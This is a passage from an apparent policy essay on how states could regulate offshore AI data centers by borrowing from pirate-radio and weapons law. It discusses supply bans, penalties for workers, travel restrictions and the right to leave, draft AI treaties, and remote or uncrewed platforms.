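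Article 109 does not apply to a floating data center, because it covers only sound and television broadcasts meant for the general public, not encrypted satellite links to paying customers. States could write a similar article for computing, though nobody appears to have proposed one. The fourth item on the list, which gives jurisdiction to any state where the transmissions can be received, would be difficult to adapt. A radio signal from a ship reaches a few neighboring countries, whereas people almost anywhere can use an AI service over the internet. Copied literally, the rule would let nearly every navy seize any unlicensed platform, and some governments would use it against commercial rivals. A narrower version could give jurisdiction only to states where the operator sells its services or where its model has caused serious harm.

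As with weapons, the ban came first. Article 109 covers only broadcasting that breaks international regulations, and the ban on broadcasting from ships was more than twenty years old when states adopted the article.

### What a platform could least do without

National laws on suppliers would not require any new boarding power. The table below applies the radio approach to the 10 MW platform in the running example. Its entries are inferred from the radio cases, and the 1965 list did not include insurance or data links.

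| Help a state could forbid | Radio equivalent | Could the platform manage without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Transmitter | Not at the start, but for years once it has them |
| Fuel and spare parts | Fuel and spare parts | Until its reserves run out |
| Crew and supply boats | Crew and supply boats | It needs few people and could recruit them in other countries |
| Insurance | Not on the list | Yes, if the owner is rich enough to bear the losses |
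| Satellite connection | Not on the list | For training, yes; for selling services, no |
| Paying customers | Advertisers | Only with a wealthy backer |

Before it starts operating, the platform would need its accelerators most. After they are delivered, a commercial operator would depend most on its satellite connection. Only a few companies sell fast connections in mid-ocean, and all of them need government licenses. Robertson also quotes a rule that no private transmitting station may operate without a license from the government it is subject to, and this rule would presumably cover a satellite terminal. A platform could get this license from a friendly flag state, but a stateless platform would have no government to apply to.

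Cutting the network connection would not stop a training run, since the operator could bring the training data aboard on disks. Sending the trained model ashore would need little bandwidth. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second, or a visitor could carry it ashore on a pocket-sized drive.

Customers resemble radio's advertisers because they supply the income. A platform that rented out 10,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each would earn at most about $175 million a year, before fuel and other costs. An operator that had spent $350 million on chips could hardly survive without that money. But cloud customers are harder to find than radio advertisers, who had to sell in the country where people were listening and whose commercials were public. A cloud customer can be anywhere, and only the bank, the operator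 and perhaps a reseller would know about the payment. An honest customer might not know that the servers are at sea. A law would therefore work best against large buyers and payment companies that had received an official notice naming the platform.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, recommends banning imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty, a measure close to the old advertising ban. The team would also offer countries that join access to supervised computing for approved uses, much as Radio 1 gave listeners a lawful source of pop music. Supervised access could draw away ordinary customers, but not an operator who went to sea to escape the training limits.

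A few governments can regulate the large operators. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of them, or 48 percent by investment value. A state may regulate its own companies abroad, so the United States could forbid these firms to run or connect an unlicensed platform. The estimate is rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects, and they warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control. An owner trying to avoid such laws would choose an operator from another country.

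The Nordic countries partly solved this problem for radio. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden passed nearly identical laws, and each treated citizens of the other four as its own. They eventually closed the stations off their coasts, although Radio Syd kept returning even after a court had sentenced its director to prison. Radio ships had to stay close to their listeners, and so to the ports of countries that wanted them gone, but a data center can operate far from its users. An agreement among neighboring countries would therefore leave it many more ports than were open to Caroline, which could still use Amsterdam.

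### Why weapons law leaves workers alone

The weapons arrangements cover cargo and, in Article 3ter of the SUA Convention, people who help fugitives escape. They do not punish ordinary seafarers, probably in part because seafarers rarely know what their containers hold. It probably also matters that a warhead is dangerous whoever delivers it, so seizing the cargo removes most of the danger.

Offshore radio stations used harmless supplies such as diesel, food and records, and they existed only as long as people kept running them. An offshore data center depends on scarce chips as well as people, who have to install the chips, keep the cooling pumps working and start the training run. Those people know where they are working, even if they don't know what the model can do.

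Recent proposals for AI treaties do cover people. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", which includes funding, hosting, teaching and supplying controlled chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Parties would penalize violations, and verification could include interviewing these researchers and monitoring where they work.

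In a post on the draft, the MIRI team says these obligations apply to people and organizations wherever they go, and it wants researchers to face the risk of arrest even if they move to a country outside the treaty. The draft itself is less clear, because it places the duty not to assist on the parties themselves and requires each party to stop prohibited research "within its jurisdiction". A government might decide that this does not include a citizen working on a foreign platform. The treaty would be stronger if it expressly covered nationals at sea, as the 1965 agreement did.

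The duty also concerns research, so it covers an engineer who improves training methods but probably not a technician who replaces fans on a platform that only runs finished models. Covering that technician would require a separate offence of knowingly working at an unauthorized facility.

### Limits on a state's own citizens

A government could try to stop its citizens from travelling to an offshore cluster. In 2017 the United States barred the use of its passports for travel to North Korea, but such a ban works best against a country with border controls. A technician could fly to a port city on an ordinary ticket and take a boat to the platform.

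Using seafarer licensing would affect fewer people but might be more effective. Ships need certified masters and officers, and a state could suspend the certificates of those who serve on or supply an unauthorized platform. The state would probably need a new law to do this, since the international rules on withdrawing certificates deal mainly with competence, safety and security. The threat would have little effect on data center technicians, who need no such certificate, and less effect on a moored platform that needs few navigating officers. States could also regulate recruiters, as Britain did when it made it an offence to hire crew for offshore radio stations. The Philippines, which supplies many of the world's seafarers, already licenses the agencies that recruit them.

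These measures must all respect the right to leave any country, including one's own, under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state may restrict this right by law only where necessary for purposes such as national security, public order or the rights of others. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 1999 that merely holding state secrets does not justify keeping someone from leaving. Confining a researcher to her country because she knows how to train large models would be even harder to justify.

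A supporter of travel bans could argue that this case is different because knowledge that helps build superintelligence could endanger everyone. That danger might justify stopping a particular person on good evidence that she was about to join a prohibited project, but not keeping thousands of researchers at home because a few might join one. The MIRI team's suggestion that governments discourage researchers from traveling to rogue states is easier to defend than a ban, at least if researchers who ignore the advice face no penalty.

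Punishing people for working offshore interferes less with their right to leave a country than stopping them from travelling. In 1967 British presenters could still leave the country, but they could be prosecuted for broadcasting at sea when they came home. In 2014 the Security Council went further and required states to make it a crime to travel abroad, or to try to, in order to take part in terrorism. Extending that approach to offshore AI clusters would require wide agreement that they are comparably dangerous, and there is no such agreement.

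If states made it an offence to work on a platform, the law should probably cover managers, recruiters and senior technical staff who know that the facility is unauthorized. Prosecuting cooks and deckhands would achieve little, since the operator could easily replace them. Any ban on supplies should also keep the radio laws' exceptions for distress and medical care, so that the ban doesn't starve the crew.

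Paying people to do other work raises fewer legal problems. Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. They propose funding jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make it more expensive for a platform to hire them.

### Remote and uncrewed platforms

Radio stations also worked from shore. One helper recalls in offshoreradio.info's *The Wet And Wild History Of Radio Caroline B* (2023) that in 1979 he taped programs that supply boats took out to the ship. The British Act covered this by making it an offence to supply a recording for broadcast.

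Remote work is much easier for a data center than for an offshore radio station. The researchers can log in from an apartment, leaving only mechanics and sailors aboard. This defeats most travel limits and seafarer licensing, but it also puts the most important people on some state's territory, where police can arrest them if they are identified. Scher and colleagues anticipate a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and their draft is meant to make each state responsible for its part. An operator could still put its researchers in a country that has not joined, and a login routed through several countries is harder to trace than a boat leaving Amsterdam.

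An uncrewed platform would make supply bans less useful as well, since nobody aboard would need food or transport. It might not need many repair visits either. At the failure rate of 0.45 percent a year mentioned earlier, an unattended cluster would lose only about 2 percent of its chips in five years. Even if each failed chip disabled its whole eight-chip server, about five-sixths of the servers would still be working. Salt, storms and broken pumps would probably do more damage than chip failures, and no large cluster has run unattended at sea for that long. Prosecutors would have to look for the workboat crews who made repairs and the people who used the cluster remotely.
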